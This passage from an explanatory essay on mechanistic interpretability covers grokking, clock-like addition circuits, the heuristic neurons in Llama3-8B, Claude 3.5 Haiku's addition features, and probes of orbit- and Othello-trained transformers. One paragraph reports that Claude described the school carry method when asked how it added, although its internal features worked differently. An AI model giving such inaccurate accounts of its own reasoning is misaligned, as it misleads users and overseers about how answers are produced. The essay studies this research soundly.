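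These results weaken the claim that meaningless sequences make language training more efficient, but they don't rule out transfer. Training on the grids or brackets in addition to a fixed amount of text still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, even with the best starting values for each network, though the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

The gains on chained questions are better evidence about reasoning, because they appeared without any improvement in loss. They are also untested against this challenge, since Stern's group didn't use stack sequences or fine-tune on such questions. Shinnick's group tuned the learning rate for the network trained without stack sequences, but different starting values might still help that network catch up. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting values, and with networks of a few billion parameters, would test whether the advantage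 on chained questions comes from the stack sequences.

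## What the trained network computes

Two networks can get the same score on unseen problems even if one applies a general rule and the other combines shortcuts that happen to cover the test. The experiments with stacks and grids identified which layers carry a benefit, but not what those layers calculate. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the calculation by looking for a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. They check it by altering the components and watching the output.

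### A rule that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic *modulo* 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no digits to work with.

In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the others until step 100,000. It took almost a million steps to solve them equally well. Power and colleagues call this late jump *grokking*. Anyone who tested the network at step 10,000 would have concluded that it could only memorise.

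The researchers chose the settings for that run to show how long the delay can be. With more data, accuracy on training and unseen equations rises roughly together. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training. For one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks memorised the training equations but never generalised, even with 95% of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like Power's. The delay therefore depends on the training conditions as well as the task.

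### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network does. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After roughly 10,000 passes through those pairs, it also solved nearly all the remaining ones.

The network adds numbers like hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It uses five clocks that run at different speeds. On one of them, each unit moves the hand by 14/113 of a full turn. Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113:

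1. The embedding layer places 50 at an angle of 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°, leaving out full turns. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles with the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching one for sines. The result is 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°.
3. The output layer gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and the result. The number 17 sits at 38.2°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

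On this clock 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 and scores 0.998. The other four clocks, which move by 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113 per unit, separate the two. The network adds up the scores:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

If all five clocks count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

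They then tracked how the rule developed by removing the five frequencies at each stage of training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss without the five frequencies rose, so the network was coming to depend on the rotations, although its ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. After that, the memorised answers faded and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

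Memorised answers and rotations both bring the training loss close to zero, so the loss alone does little to favour either. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay favours the rotations because they need smaller parameters. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. Power's slowest run grokked without weight decay, so it can't be the only possible cause.

The trained network's rule covers every pair of the 113 numbers in the table, but it doesn't extend to larger numbers or to another modulus.

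### Many partial rules

Language models that learn arithmetic from mixed text seem to use a less tidy method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, without further training on arithmetic. Each problem had two numbers and a one-token answer, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and the models had to answer without writing any steps.

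When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later MLP layers raise the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this. Most respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even. Researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and called the collection a *bag of heuristics*.

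Here is how such rules could produce 158. The first is the neuron just described, and the other two are invented. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 120 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, though each rule alone allows other numbers. For 17 × 24, rounding and the last digit left ten candidates. A few more rules of this kind would leave only 408, so shortcuts can sometimes remove all of the loss.

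A neuron can respond to a pattern without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, the researchers switched neurons off. First they disabled all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the rule, and it fell less on other problems. Then they took one problem at a time, predicted from its numbers and answer which rules should matter, and disabled neurons belonging to those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero.

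Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in training, so the researchers could check whether it had started with a different method and later switched, as Nanda's network did. They found no sign of a switch. The rules built up gradually and already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the types of rule themselves, and that all four models represent a number like 226 as a single token. A model that processes each digit separately could more easily learn to add column by column.

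Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. Their account overlaps with that of Nikankin's group, because a neuron for results that end in 8 responds once every ten numbers, and a position on a circle with ten steps gives the last digit. Nikankin's group accepts that models use such periodic features but considers them only part of the mechanism. Whether a model is said to have one procedure or many rules therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

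### The same components in unrelated texts

A partial rule can still be useful in many places if the network applies it wherever a text calls for a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a case of this that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They break the model's activity down into *features*, each of which ideally corresponds to a property a person can recognise.

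When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works like an entry in a memorised addition table, giving a final digit of 5 for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

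The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is probably 45. In a list of references, the feature helps predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model is adding.

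Addition helps a model predict the dates in a reference list, although nobody writes such lists to teach addition. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can reward a reusable calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had other training too, but old astronomical tables and reference lists are typical pretraining text. The result also supports part of the substitutes view, since the reusable component is a lookup table. The researchers couldn't explain how the model recognises that a reference requires addition, and recognising when a calculation applies may be the harder part in a new subject.

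Other researchers have found that networks reuse circuits across closely related tasks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) took a small network that could add, inserted it into a larger one, and trained the larger one on both addition and subtraction. The larger network used the addition circuit extensively for both. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links this reuse to transfer between ways of writing the same arithmetic, and cites earlier work in which one circuit handled both digits and Spanish number words.

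The evidence for sharing between arithmetic and language is much weaker. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the circuits for both in five models and found them largely separate. Even the circuits for parsing sentences and parsing arithmetic expressions had little in common, though both tasks involve nested parts. The conclusion is tentative because the prompts were all in English and the language tasks were mixed. The result makes far transfer through shared arithmetic circuits less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shared habit of checking and backtracking, which these simple tasks don't involve.

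### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary coordinates. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position.

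Their *inductive bias probe* tests how such a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. In one of their simpler cases, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled sequences, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organises sequences by position should always give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, and should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions.

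In the planet experiment, the *state* (masses, relative positions and velocities) replaces position on the line, and the labels are simple functions of the state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which according to Newton is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

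where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, a program searched for a formula to fit the network's predictions and found a different one in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the program received predictions from a simple method with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

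Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This goes a little too far, because a program that fits formulas to data will find one for almost any set of numbers. But the formulas it found show that the predicted forces were too inaccurate to reveal the law.

Another objection is that predicting these orbits doesn't require Newton's law. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every path was an ellipse. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly infer the mass from the path. Vafa's group partly dealt with this by supplying two of the true forces from each test system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The results were still poor in both cases.

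*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the design of the network and its input. Vafa's network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and only partly learned which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The reply proposes predicting coordinates as numbers and making the network robust to noise. It also finds that a network trained to predict the next position learned a model based on the shape of the orbit, like Kepler's, when it saw a long history, and one based on local forces, like Newton's, when it saw a short one.

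The probe also has limits, as Vafa's results for the board game Othello show. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. On the probe, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were fine-tuned to identify which colour had more pieces, the transformer already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one starting from random parameters. Training on moves therefore helped a great deal with a new question about the board, a benefit the probe did not detect.

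When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. Such errors fit the training objective, because predicting the next move does not directly require a network to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

### What internal evidence can decide

Evidence from inside a network can identify the method behind a correct answer. If Claude had remembered the date of the *Polymer* volume, for example, swapping the addition features should not have changed the answer to 1998. Influence functions can't distinguish recall from addition, because they only link an answer to training documents. Measuring how far a network's activations have moved during training can't distinguish them either. Knowing the method also suggests where it will fail, so a set of rules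 for results up to 1,000 needs testing on larger numbers.

Failing to find a general rule is weaker evidence than finding one, because the analysis may have missed it. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found a dense mixture of frequencies instead of a few clocks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those analyses used the wrong mathematical tool, and that the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by these exponents, they found the clocks.

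The same methods could show whether gains in two subjects have a common cause. Suppose training on worked mathematics also improves a model's answers about science. Researchers could find the components responsible for the gain in mathematics, restore them to their state before that training, and test the model on science again. If the science gain disappeared while the answers stayed readable, the two gains would share a mechanism. If the science gain remained, something else in the training must have caused it. This would be much harder than tracing 36 + 59, because a long solution contains thousands of tokens and the relevant components may differ from one step to the next.
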